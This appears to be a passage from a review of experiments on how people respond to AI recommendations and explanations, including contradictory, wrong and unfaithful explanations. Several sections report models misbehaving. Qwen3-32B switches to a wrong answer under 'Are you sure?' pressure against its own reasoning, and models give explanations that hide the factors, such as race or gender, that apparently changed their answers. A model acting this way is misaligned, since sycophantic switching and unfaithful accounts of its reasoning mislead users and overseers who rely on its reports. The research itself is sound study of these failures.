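So about two thirds of the gain came from the minority of questions where the AI's main answer was already right. The researchers also noticed that people fixated on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. People seem to treat two answers in a fixed order much like a recommendation and a backup. Randomizing the order might help, but it would remove useful information about which answer the AI considers more likely.

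People did no worse on the questions that the AI got wrong, so Xu and colleagues' term "over-reliance" is too harsh for the average result. In the fact-checking experiments, by contrast, explanations with a wrong verdict often left people worse off than no help did. Some participants in the two-answer experiment did use a wrong suggestion as a shortcut, particularly on tedious questions, but others found the right answer faster because a suggestion was nearly right. Two answers seem to have helped people adopt the AI's knowledge without helping them much to correct its mistakes.

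### When a recommendation is the better help

Recommendations are quick to use. In the income experiment, people who saw only the AI's estimate took no longer than people without help. In the tutoring experiment, people took about 6 or 7 seconds with the label alone and 10 to 12 seconds when they also saw written reasons. Poulidis and colleagues say that naming the action is clearly right when, for example, a pilot on course for a mid-air collision needs to know which way to turn.

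Recommendations also make sense when the AI is better than the user and people can't easily tell when it is wrong. In the tutoring experiment, anyone who followed every label would have scored 80%, and no group came close. The trained tutors averaged 71% across all conditions and the other participants 75%, largely because tutors overrode more correct labels. Chen and colleagues call this under-reliance by experts. Encouraging these tutors to think harder for themselves would probably not have helped, because their own judgment had lowered their scores.

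This argument depends on the AI being better than the people it advises. Software that recommends sepsis treatments has looked good in technical tests, but critics found that early versions gave nonsensical advice and under-treated the sickest patients. Sivaraman and colleagues doubt that the available records are good enough to produce recommendations that beat doctors' own decisions. Where they aren't, information about similar patients is more useful than a recommendation the doctor would have to spend time refuting.

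Earlier experiments also had mixed results on how much a recommendation adds to reasons. Kornowicz reviews several in which people classified short texts. In one, highlighted words improved decisions slightly and adding the AI's answer improved them further. In another, explanations helped and recommendations added nothing. In a third, where the AI was worse than the participants, neither helped.

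An assistant can vary its help from one decision to the next. Kornowicz also describes a system by Ma and colleagues that showed its recommendation only when it was more likely than the user to be right about the case. Otherwise, it gave the explanation alone. People thought more independently with this system and relied less on wrong advice. The software that Buçinca and colleagues trained to maximise accuracy also varied its help, according to how uncertain the AI was and how much the person enjoyed effortful thinking. In both experiments, people using it made significantly more accurate decisions than people who got any other kind of AI support.

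## Explanations that contradict the recommendation

A contradiction should be easier to catch than a false statement, because readers can spot it from the reply alone, without knowing the subject or looking it up. For example, a parent who reads that evenings with the children matter most, and then reads advice to take a promotion that would use up those evenings, can see the conflict without knowing anything else about the job.

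### Contradictions in conversation

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024. Each person thought aloud while answering three questions with definite answers, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. They could ask ChatGPT follow-up questions and open any sources it gave, but they could not search the web themselves.

People followed ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. When they tried the same questions again with suggested prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong", they submitted the same answer as before in 44 of the 47 cases.

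People who noticed contradictions treated them as a warning. In one reply, ChatGPT stated that Paris had hosted the Olympics more times than Tokyo, but also that each city had hosted twice. One participant, asking whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded, noticed that ChatGPT dated the car first to 2008 and then to 2006. They spent three more rounds checking individual facts and got the right answer. Sources also helped. In 7 of the 11 cases where people reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, they had checked a source.

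### The Brazil question

Sixteen people are too few to measure an effect, so Kim and colleagues followed up with a preregistered experiment, whose plan they published before collecting data. The 308 participants each answered eight questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta. Its replies were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations, one per question, and never learned whether their answers were correct.

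The questions came from books of odd facts, and the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. They had ChatGPT write the explanations by asking it why a given answer was correct, even when it was not. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer:

- Do more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil? The answer was yes, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.
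- Do the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water? The answer was the skin, but the explanation gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.
- Do all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young? The answer was yes, but the explanation mentioned that echidnas lay eggs.

In the first case, Brazil's share is 213 million out of 430 million, or about 50%, whereas two thirds would be 287 million. The explanation left out this calculation, described Brazil's share as "a significant majority" and concluded that the answer was accurate. The explanation about skin even included an excuse, that skin comes out ahead because it covers so much of the body. To see the contradiction, people had to trust the numbers over the reassuring words around them.

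This table shows how people responded to wrong answers. The last row averages the published results with and without links:

| Shown with a wrong answer | Followed it | Answered correctly | Rated the justification (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent explanation | 83.3% | 16.7% | 5.59 |
| Contradictory explanation | 69.7% | 30.3% | 5.13 |
| No explanation | 73.2% | 26.8% | 3.36 |

Contradictions significantly reduced over-reliance, by almost 14 points, but about seven in ten people still followed an answer that its explanation contradicted. Nineteen participants wrote that they had rejected answers because Theta contradicted itself, and one worked out that Brazil's share was closer to 50% than 66%.

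Kim and colleagues report less over-reliance with contradictory explanations than with none, but the gap is only 3.5 points, which chance could easily produce. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation without making people much more suspicious than they would have been of an answer alone. People also thought a contradictory explanation justified the answer far better than no explanation did.

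The evidence comes from only three questions. Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions themselves, so they were comparing these three questions with nine different ones, and people may have found the claim about Brazil harder to believe whatever the explanation. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment cannot show whether contradictions also make people less likely to follow good advice.

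### What links to sources added

The main experiment also measured the separate effects of explanations and links. The overall accuracy figures here are averages for right and wrong answers, which were equally common:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
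| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the AI's answer, they followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions on which intuition misleads. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was significant. Even so, people who saw links did barely better than chance.

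Links alone were best when Theta was wrong, and links with an explanation were best when it was right. By the same break-even calculation as for the fact-checking experiments, adding an explanation to the links pays off once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time:

8.7 / (8.7 + 6.5) ≈ 57%

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. People who opened a source still followed the wrong answer 63% of the time.

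Twenty-nine participants also wrote that they had rejected an answer because it came without links to sources. This was a poor way to judge answers in this experiment, because right and wrong answers were equally likely to have links. The links were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or broken ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

### Contradictions attached to good advice

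Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested the case missing from the Theta experiment. They showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the label in an existing collection of moral judgments.

Some people saw sound reasoning. For others, the researchers reversed the claim in a step that the verdict depended on, so that it contradicted the rest. This comes close to giving reasons for the opposite verdict, though the altered reasoning did not make a full case for it. Two other groups saw reasoning with a missing step or an invented detail.

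| | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with sound reasoning (1–7) | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Agreement with contradictory reasoning (1–7) | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Reported an error in sound reasoning | 4% | 27% |
| Reported an error in contradictory reasoning | 55% | 82% |

Explanations that contradicted the AI's verdict lowered agreement with good verdicts by 1.24 points and with bad ones by only 0.09. The gap in agreement between good and bad verdicts shrank from 3.3 points to 2.2, so the contradictions left people worse at telling good verdicts from bad. Averaged over both kinds of verdict, trust fell from 3.23 to 2.33.

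Contradictions had less effect on agreement with the bad verdicts because people already disagreed with them. But Theta's wrong answers were plausible, and contradictions made people follow them less. Together, the two experiments suggest that a contradiction reduces agreement wherever people would otherwise have agreed, whether or not the advice is right.

In the table, people reported errors more often when they disliked the verdict, even when the reasoning was sound. The contradiction itself raised error reports by nearly as much for good verdicts (51 points) as for bad ones (55 points). Disagreement seems to have made people readier to call any reasoning faulty, without making them much better at finding real faults. This partly undercuts the conclusion by Park, Deng and colleagues that people scrutinise reasoning less when they agree with the verdict.

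Across all the flawed explanations, people who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99, much lower than the 3.12 among those who missed it. Trust among those who missed the error was close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Confident wording reduced error reporting to 40.5%, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording, but did not significantly change trust or agreement.

The experiment probably overstates how often people would notice a contradiction on their own, because participants first had to answer whether the reasoning contained an error. It also measured agreement on a scale, without requiring anyone to act on a verdict.

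### When parts of the system disagree

Sometimes a system shows users that its parts produced different conclusions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars' asking prices were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 made three assessments of each car, one from the photographs, one from specifications such as mileage and age, and one from both. The assessment based on both was the recommendation.

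Half of the participants saw only the recommendation, while the others also saw the two partial verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. Half of each group also got explanations. Only two verdicts were possible, so whenever the partial verdicts differed, one of them contradicted the recommendation. Some people therefore read reasons for "overpriced" next to a recommendation of "reasonable".

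| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Parts disagreed, not shown | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Parts disagreed, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Parts agreed, not shown | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Parts agreed, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |

Seeing the disagreement had almost no effect, but seeing agreement made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, this improved their decisions by 3.8 points on balance, though it also made them miss more of the AI's mistakes.

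It was sensible for participants to ignore disagreement between the parts, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the recommendation was right 75% of the time whether or not the parts agreed. Mishra and colleagues nevertheless describe the disagreement as a signal that went unused. Participants' mistake was to treat agreement as confirmation, because both partial verdicts came from the same model and could share its errors. The experiment does not show how people would respond to a system whose disagreements do predict mistakes, particularly if they had time to learn this from feedback, which these participants did not get.

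Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 points, from 61.8% to 63.9% among people who did not see the partial verdicts and from 63.1% to 66.9% among those who did. People with explanations followed right advice more often (74.6% compared with 69.9%). They overrode wrong advice slightly less often (37.7% compared with 40.0%), but the difference was not significant. There is no sign that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Accepting every recommendation would have produced 75% correct decisions, more than any group achieved.

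People reacted to the contradiction about Brazil but not to the one about cars. One likely reason is that the population figures settle the question, so a reader who does the sum knows which half of the reply to reject. Two conflicting opinions about a car show only that there is some doubt. Each explanation covered one set of information, and none explained why the photographs and specifications had led to different verdicts.

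### How often reasoning and answers disagree

How often an AI system's explanation contradicts its recommendation depends on the model, the task and what counts as a contradiction. Most measurements are of reasoning traces, which users may see in full, in summary or not at all.

In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to compare three models' reasoning with their answers on safety tests. Claude flagged 0% to 26% of responses, depending on the model and test. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it flagged 1% of responses to open-ended moral questions and 26% of responses to multiple-choice questions about which stage of a model's development a text came from.

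In most of the flagged responses, the reasoning was missing or too thin to lead to any answer, so these were not real contradictions. A minority were outright reversals. In one, Gemini was reasoning about a piece of computer code and first leaned towards "pretraining", then concluded that the question looked like part of an evaluation, but still answered "pretraining". Santano had only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, so some of the apparent gaps may come from the summaries.

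*Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports a lower figure for models that handle both images and text, with logical contradictions in an average of 2.74% of responses. The true rate may be higher, because when a response had several faults, the counting rule gave priority to another fault. Contradictions are also hard to count. In *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), only 34.0% of the models' reasoning stated an explicit answer that researchers could compare with the final one.

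Training can make the problem worse. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four small Qwen models to reason about images, rewarding correct and properly formatted answers but not sound reasoning. The most consistent model's reasoning failed to match its answer in 8–16% of responses, depending on the test. The smallest model did much worse, reaching 100% on one set of puzzles. These figures count reasoning that reached no clear conclusion as a mismatch. When the researchers also rewarded consistency, the most consistent model's rate on those puzzles fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, and its accuracy hardly changed.

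Pressure from users can also lead a model to give an answer that contradicts its reasoning. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged models up to eight times per question without giving them any new evidence. In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a question about where tonsil tissue is found. After the user asked "Are you sure?", its reasoning again concluded that the answer was C, but it replied D.

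Qwen3-32B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 12% of general-knowledge questions. In about half of these cases, its reasoning still supported the right answer when it first switched, so this kind of contradiction affected roughly 6% of questions. On arithmetic problems, it switched only 4% of the time, and its reasoning was still right in about a third of those cases. A user who asks "Are you sure?" as a check may therefore create the contradiction.

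### Which half to believe

When an AI system's reasoning and answer disagree, neither is consistently the right one. In the models that Cao and colleagues trained, the final answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning. But Theta's figures for Brazil were a better guide than its answer, and *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a case in which Grok 4.20's reasoning reached the correct option but the model submitted a different one. When Li and colleagues rewrote answers to match the reasoning, accuracy fell on both sets of multiple-choice questions. When the user pushed a wrong option, the reasoning had also mentioned that option.

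How much a contradiction should lower someone's trust depends on how much more common contradictions are with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, and contradicts itself in 2% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. That makes 16 contradictory replies with right answers and 20 with wrong ones. The chance that a contradictory reply is wrong is 20 / 36, or about 56%, compared with 20% for replies in general. If contradictions were equally common with right and wrong answers, the chance would stay at 20%.

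Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them. Detection looks feasible, since the six models that Park, Deng and colleagues tested caught 70–94% of the planted contradictions. But their results with people suggest that highlighting could also make readers less likely to agree with good advice. Highlighting would be most useful where readers can find out which statement is correct, as with Brazil's population, or where the system's contradictions are known to be associated with wrong answers.

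## Wrong explanations for correct recommendations

People often need to know the subject to notice a factual error, such as the bird app's red crown, but not to notice a contradiction. Experiments with birds, buildings and logic puzzles have tested the effects of wrong explanations for correct recommendations.

### Four combinations of advice and explanation

Morrison and colleagues sort AI replies by whether the recommendation is right and whether the explanation is right. Their bird experiment has examples of all four combinations:

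| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | Correctly names a magnolia warbler and mentions its yellow belly and striped breast | Correctly names a cerulean warbler but mentions a grey head, which the species does not have |
| Wrong recommendation | Mistakes another bird for a Bewick's wren, but describes that wren accurately | Mistakes another bird for a yellow-billed cuckoo, and describes the cuckoo wrongly too |

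A "right" explanation here is one that fits the species the AI named, even if it named the wrong species.

Experiments that score only the recommendation compare how people respond to correct and wrong recommendations. They usually assume the explanations are correct, so they don't measure the effect of wrong ones. Suppose correct and wrong explanations are equally common, and people follow 80% of correct recommendations. They might do so whatever the explanation, or they might follow 90% when the explanation is correct and 70% when it is wrong. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, sorted 26 earlier studies by whether the recommendations and explanations were correct. Only five included wrong explanations, and only three of those paired them with correct recommendations.

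### Birds: errors that people could see

Morrison and colleagues recruited 136 people, many through birdwatching and conservation groups. A short identification test divided them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 novices, who averaged 39%. Everyone then identified 12 birds, three from each cell of the table, so the AI was right half the time. For each bird, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and explanation, and answered again.

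Some participants read a one-sentence description of the bird. Others saw the three photographs that the AI's software rated as most similar. The researchers counted the photographs as a wrong explanation if at least two showed a species other than the one the AI had named. For one correctly identified Nashville warbler, the photographs showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

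Two measures compare people's answers before and after the advice:

right advice taken = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

wrong advice resisted = right answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

| | Right advice taken: right explanation | Right advice taken: wrong explanation | Wrong advice resisted: right explanation | Wrong advice resisted: wrong explanation |
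|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, photographs | 91% | 65% | 4% | 6% |
| Experts, photographs | 56% | 40% | 29% | 57% |
| Novices, text | 89% | 86% | 5% | 0% |
| Experts, text | 43% | 50% | 49% | 40% |

The paper states that experts who read text followed correct advice more often when the explanation was also correct, but its other figures imply the opposite, which is the order shown here.

Wrong photographs made novices 26 points less likely to accept right advice, a statistically significant drop. The 16-point drop among experts was of borderline significance. Wrong descriptions made no detectable difference to novices, probably because anyone can see that three photographs show three different birds, but a novice doesn't know whether a cerulean warbler has a grey head. Experts should have known, but they may have ignored the descriptions, which were so generic that even accurate ones could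 fit several species.

Novices' final accuracy fell from 49% with correct photographic explanations to 37% with incorrect ones. With text explanations, it fell from 49% to 43%. The paper reports these pairs of figures for the opposite groups, but only this arrangement fits the group sizes it gives. With correct explanations, novices were about as accurate as they would have been if they had always followed the AI's recommendation.

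Wrong photographs also helped experts resist wrong advice, which they did 57% of the time, compared with 29% when the photographs matched the AI's answer. But some of the wrong photographs gave away the right answer. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler but showed three photographs of Tennessee warblers.

Morrison and colleagues also varied the tone, from "This is definitely" to "This might be", but this had no detectable effect on either measure. When asked which tone they preferred, 31 participants said it should depend on how confident the AI was.

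*Imperfections of XAI*, the later paper by Spitzer and colleagues, almost certainly reanalyses the same data rather than testing these results again, since the team, the bird task and the number of participants (136) are all the same. It adds a measure of cognitive style, meaning whether someone takes in information better through words or images, and reports that this affected people's decisions with the different kinds of explanation.

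### Architecture: what people knew afterwards

*Don't Be Fooled* tested whether wrong explanations leave people with wrong ideas after they stop using the AI. Spitzer and colleagues chose a subject that most people know little about, the differences between Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings. The 160 participants read a description of each style, then classified six buildings without help, 12 with whatever help their group of 40 received, and six more without help. At the end, they described each style in their own words.

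The AI's answers came from GPT-4o and were always right. The wrong explanations mentioned features visible in the picture but attributed them to the wrong style, so participants could not spot the error by looking at the building. They could reopen the style descriptions during the main task, but this took an extra click.

In this table, the scores before help come from subtracting each group's reported improvement from its final score:

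| Help in the main task | Before | With help | Afterwards, without help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer alone | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer with right explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer with wrong explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Because the advice was always right, every mistake in the three groups with AI help came from rejecting it. Out of 12 buildings, people made about 1.7 mistakes with wrong explanations and 0.9 with right ones, a significant difference. But people with wrong explanations did almost as well as people who saw only the AI's answer, which suggests that the difference arose mostly because right explanations helped.

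The results do not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that wrong explanations impaired people's "procedural knowledge", their ability to do the task themselves. In the final test, people who had seen wrong explanations scored 9 points lower than people who had seen right ones. This difference is about half a building out of six and was not statistically significant. They had also started almost 7 points behind, before anyone saw an explanation. Both groups improved, by 11 points for those who saw wrong explanations and 14 for those who saw right ones.

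Spitzer and colleagues also point to the drop in scores after the AI was removed. Scores fell by 22.7 points for people who had seen wrong explanations, but they fell by nearly as much, 22.5 points, for people who had seen only the answer. Both groups had lost an adviser that was always right, which would lower anyone's score.

The written descriptions are better evidence that people absorbed the errors. A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades agreed well with those of two human markers. People who had seen wrong explanations scored significantly lower, by almost 8 points, than people who had seen only the answer. They also scored lower than the other two groups, but not significantly.

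Wrong explanations may therefore have damaged people's understanding of the styles more than their ability to recognise them. This is quite possible, since someone can recognise an Art Deco building but be wrong about what makes it Art Deco. These participants also had little reason to doubt what they had read. Their average trust rating was 47%, compared with 49% for people given correct explanations.

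The session took about 15 minutes, and the final test came straight after the main task, so we don't know whether the errors lasted. Every explanation in this group was wrong, which is unlikely in practice. An occasional wrong explanation might do more damage if the system's explanations are usually right, because people would have learned to believe them.

### Logic puzzles: the right answer for a bad reason

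*Explanations considered harmful*, by Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, used misleading explanations that supported the right answer for a reason that had nothing to do with the puzzle. In one puzzle, people had to find the odd one out in a list of words. The AI correctly chose "flowers" but said that the other words were colours, when they were all names of flowers.

The participants were 22 students on a master's course in artificial intelligence. They solved 19 puzzles with what looked like ChatGPT, although the researchers had written the replies in advance:

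- 7 right answers with right explanations
- 6 right answers with misleading explanations
- 6 wrong answers with misleading explanations

Nine of the right answers came in a row at the start, to build trust.

When the AI's answer was right, students were significantly less accurate with misleading explanations than with correct ones. The paper does not list the average scores, but it reports a large effect. A randomly chosen score with correct explanations would be higher than one with misleading explanations about 79% of the time. The true effect may be even larger, because the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier.

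Still, the study is small, with only six or seven puzzles per condition. The paper also reports that misleading explanations did more harm to weaker students, but this compares the top and bottom quarters of 22 students, with five or six in each, and the researchers sorted them by their scores in the same experiment.

Cabitza and colleagues call the result the "XAI halo effect", but they describe it in two almost opposite ways. By their definition, a wrong explanation makes people wary of the AI's advice, so they discard the advice even when it is right. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues use the term in this sense in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a later paper from the same group. In the discussion of the original paper, however, Cabitza and colleagues say that students were satisfied with the explanation and didn't notice anything wrong. Their evidence is that the students were not significantly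 less confident in their answers.

The definition fits the results better. Every misleading explanation supported the AI's correct answer, so a student who believed the explanation would have answered correctly. The extra mistakes must have come from students who rejected the advice. Unchanged confidence does not contradict this, because students rated confidence in their own final answer, and a student who overruled the AI may still feel sure of that answer. With 22 people, the study could also have missed a real drop in confidence.

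### Random and empty explanations

Some explanations are irrelevant rather than wrong. Lai and Tan (2019) ran an early test of such explanations, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the experiment in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw a heat map, either real or random, over the text of the review. People accepted the verdict least often when it came alone, more often with a random heat map, and most often with a real one.

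Accuracy followed the same order, and even random heat maps seemed to help. But Guo and colleagues found that the AI was consistently better than the participants at this task, so anything that made people agree with it more would have raised their scores.

Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in the same year. These looked like justifications but contained no relevant information, as when a shop assistant says an item is out of stock because there are none left. According to Cabitza and colleagues, the empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones.

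Newer experiments suggest that empty explanations have less effect on what people do. In Shymanski and colleagues' study, chess players learned no more from empty explanations than from none. In Warren and colleagues' study, fact-checkers followed the AI about as often with an empty explanation as with a real one. But neither study directly replicates Eiband's, which measured trust.

### Explanations that are partly wrong

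Most real explanations are partly correct. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much error in explanations people can tolerate while learning how an AI makes decisions. They showed 200 people wavy lines on a chart. Each line contained a hidden peak or dip, and a simulated AI labelled the line "A" for a peak or "B" for a dip. A coloured band showed which part of the line had determined the label, but not whether that part was a peak or a dip.

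Participants predicted the AI's label for 20 lines and saw the right answer each time. They then did 20 more without feedback. For some groups, the researchers moved the band sideways so that it covered only part of the hidden feature. Guessing would give 50%:

| Overlap between band and feature | Labels predicted correctly | Described the right pattern | Described a wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
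| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people | 31 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | 25 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 33 of 48 |

The remaining participants described no pattern in the lines. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, but accuracy dropped significantly between 85% and 70%. It hardly fell after that, probably because people were already close to guessing. Someone whose band was slightly out of place might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the AI was looking at the overall trend of the line.

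People were also poor judges of what they had learned. Their ratings of the explanations correlated with how well they predicted the labels, but only when the explanations were fully correct.

These percentages are not a general threshold for how accurate explanations need to be. Moving a band away from a narrow peak can hide the only feature that matters, whereas a paragraph with one false sentence may still contain the main reason. The task was also hard, since most people described a wrong pattern even when the band was in the right place. Because participants had to predict the AI's answers, the experiment shows what people learn from flawed explanations, but not whether they would reject good advice because of them.

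### Noticing the error

Together, these experiments suggest that people who notice an error in the explanation may reject correct advice, while people who miss it may accept the advice and learn something false.

The evidence that wrong explanations lead people to reject correct recommendations is stronger. Novices rejected correct answers when the photographs plainly showed other birds, but not when the error was in a description they couldn't check. The logic students made more mistakes even though the misleading explanations supported the right answers. The moral judgment experiment by Park, Deng and colleagues also fits, since people who reported an error trusted the AI less than people who missed it.

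Evidence that people learn the errors comes mainly from the experiments with descriptions of building styles and with wavy lines, where participants received no advice. The bird, building and puzzle experiments did not record whether people noticed each error, so the link between missing an error and learning it is an inference.

Expertise makes some errors easier to notice, but even a novice can see that three photographs don't match, and an expert may skip a vague description without checking it. People who notice an error also don't have to reject the recommendation. An expert who knows that cerulean warblers don't have grey heads can ignore that detail and still recognise the bird.

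A wrong explanation can lead someone to reject a correct recommendation, which immediately makes their decision worse, and measures of decision accuracy count that mistake. If the person accepts the recommendation but learns something false from the explanation, those measures record only a correct decision. A novice birdwatcher who learns from an app that cerulean warblers have grey heads may not discover the error until they try to identify another bird without the app.

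## Explanations that do not report how the recommendation was reached

An explanation can be true and support the recommendation without being the reason the system made it. Expertise does little to help people detect this mismatch, because the explanation may contain no mistakes.

Mayne and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to predict from 1994 US census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. It answered yes for a white woman who had never married and worked full time as an executive manager. Its long explanation described her occupation as the main factor, and acknowledged that women earned less than men and that she had no bachelor's degree. The explanation did not mention her race or marital status, but when the researchers changed those two details, making her Black and divorced, the model's answer changed to no.

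Someone who read only the first reply would have had little reason to doubt it, because it gives a good reason for the answer and includes some reasons against it. A reader would expect the same answer for the second woman, who had the same job, hours and education. The change in the answer suggests that something else mattered, but it doesn't show whether that was race, marital status or both.

### Can an explanation predict the next answer?

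To find out how often explanations are informative about a model's decisions, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions covered seven subjects, including heart disease, employees who might resign, and dilemmas for self-driving cars. For each pair, the test worked like this:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers take a similar question, usually from the same collection of real cases, with one or two details changed.
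3. An observer sees the original question and answer, and predicts how the model will answer the altered question.
4. The observer predicts again, this time after reading the explanation.
5. The model answers the altered question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The observers were five other AI models. The researchers measured the gain from explanations as a share of the room for improvement, as Gajos and Mamykina did for learning about nutrition. If observers predict 70% of answers correctly without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 10 / 30, or about 33%. A gain of 100% would mean that observers predicted every answer correctly with explanations, and a negative gain would mean that explanations misled them on average.

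Explanations from all 18 models helped the observers, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points in accuracy. The best models' explanations therefore corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

These gains do not prove that the models knew how they had reached their answers. Any sensible account of a case might help an observer. Mayne and colleagues checked this by swapping in explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer:

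| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations were significantly better than another model's, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of some self-knowledge. But another model's explanation provided about nine tenths of the gain. Models that agree on an answer may often use similar criteria, in which case one model's explanation could be partly true of the other. Still, only the 2 to 4 point advantage of a model's own explanations is evidence of self-knowledge.

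In some cases, whether observers correctly predicted a model's answer depended on which model's explanation they read. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time there, whereas Sonnet 4.5 emphasised that her pay and position were low for her age and education. The researchers then changed her file to give her a few more years at the company and a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted these new answers correctly when they read each model's own explanation and incorrectly when they read the other model's. Both explanations are plausible, so a manager could not have worked out from the saleswoman's file which one described which model.

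The experiment is a limited guide to what people would learn. The observers were AI models, and human readers might notice less or skip the explanation. Most of the questions also asked for one of two answers about a short list of facts. It is harder to say what would count as a correct prediction when a chatbot gives open-ended career advice.

### Same principle, opposite choice

Some explanations can be very bad even when explanations help on average. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. The rate was about 7% for leading models, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. It was about twice as high for small open models, at 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 and 12.9% for the smallest Gemma 3.

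Their main example is a dilemma about a self-driving car. The car can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four people inside, or swerve and kill four people who are crossing on a red signal. Both groups consist of two doctors, an executive and one other person. Only their gender changes between the two versions:

| | If the car continues | If the car swerves | Choice of both models |
|---|---|---|---|
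| Original question | Four men in the car die | Four women crossing die | Continue |
| Genders swapped | Four women in the car die | Four men crossing die | Swerve |

Claude Opus 4.5 explained its first choice by the principle of not actively harming others. GPT-5.2 gave a similar reason, that the car should not deliberately turn towards pedestrians. Both principles apply equally after the swap, so an observer who believed either explanation would expect the car to continue. But both models chose to swerve, so in each version they chose the option that killed the men.

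The victims' gender is the obvious explanation for the switch, but one pair of answers is not conclusive. Each model answered each question once, and models do not always give the same answer when asked again, so a model that was close to undecided could have switched by chance. Asking each version of the question many times would show whether the victims' gender consistently changed the choice.

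Mayne and colleagues collected repeated answers from two models to estimate how much this randomness affected their overall results. An observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78% for the larger Qwen 3 model and 91% for the larger Gemma 3 model. The actual gains were about 35% for both. Randomness therefore accounts for roughly a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's.

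The self-driving dilemmas also produced the smallest gain of the seven subjects, 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. This is discouraging for people who ask chatbots about difficult personal choices, because the principle a model says decided its answer may be a poor guide to what it would recommend in a similar case.

### Doubts about explanations and about the tests

In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that models' explanations of themselves are "questionably faithful" for three reasons. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without information about how that process worked. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the decision and the account of it are not separate. And models can produce coherent but misleading reasons because they tend to agree with users, invent facts or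 show biases.

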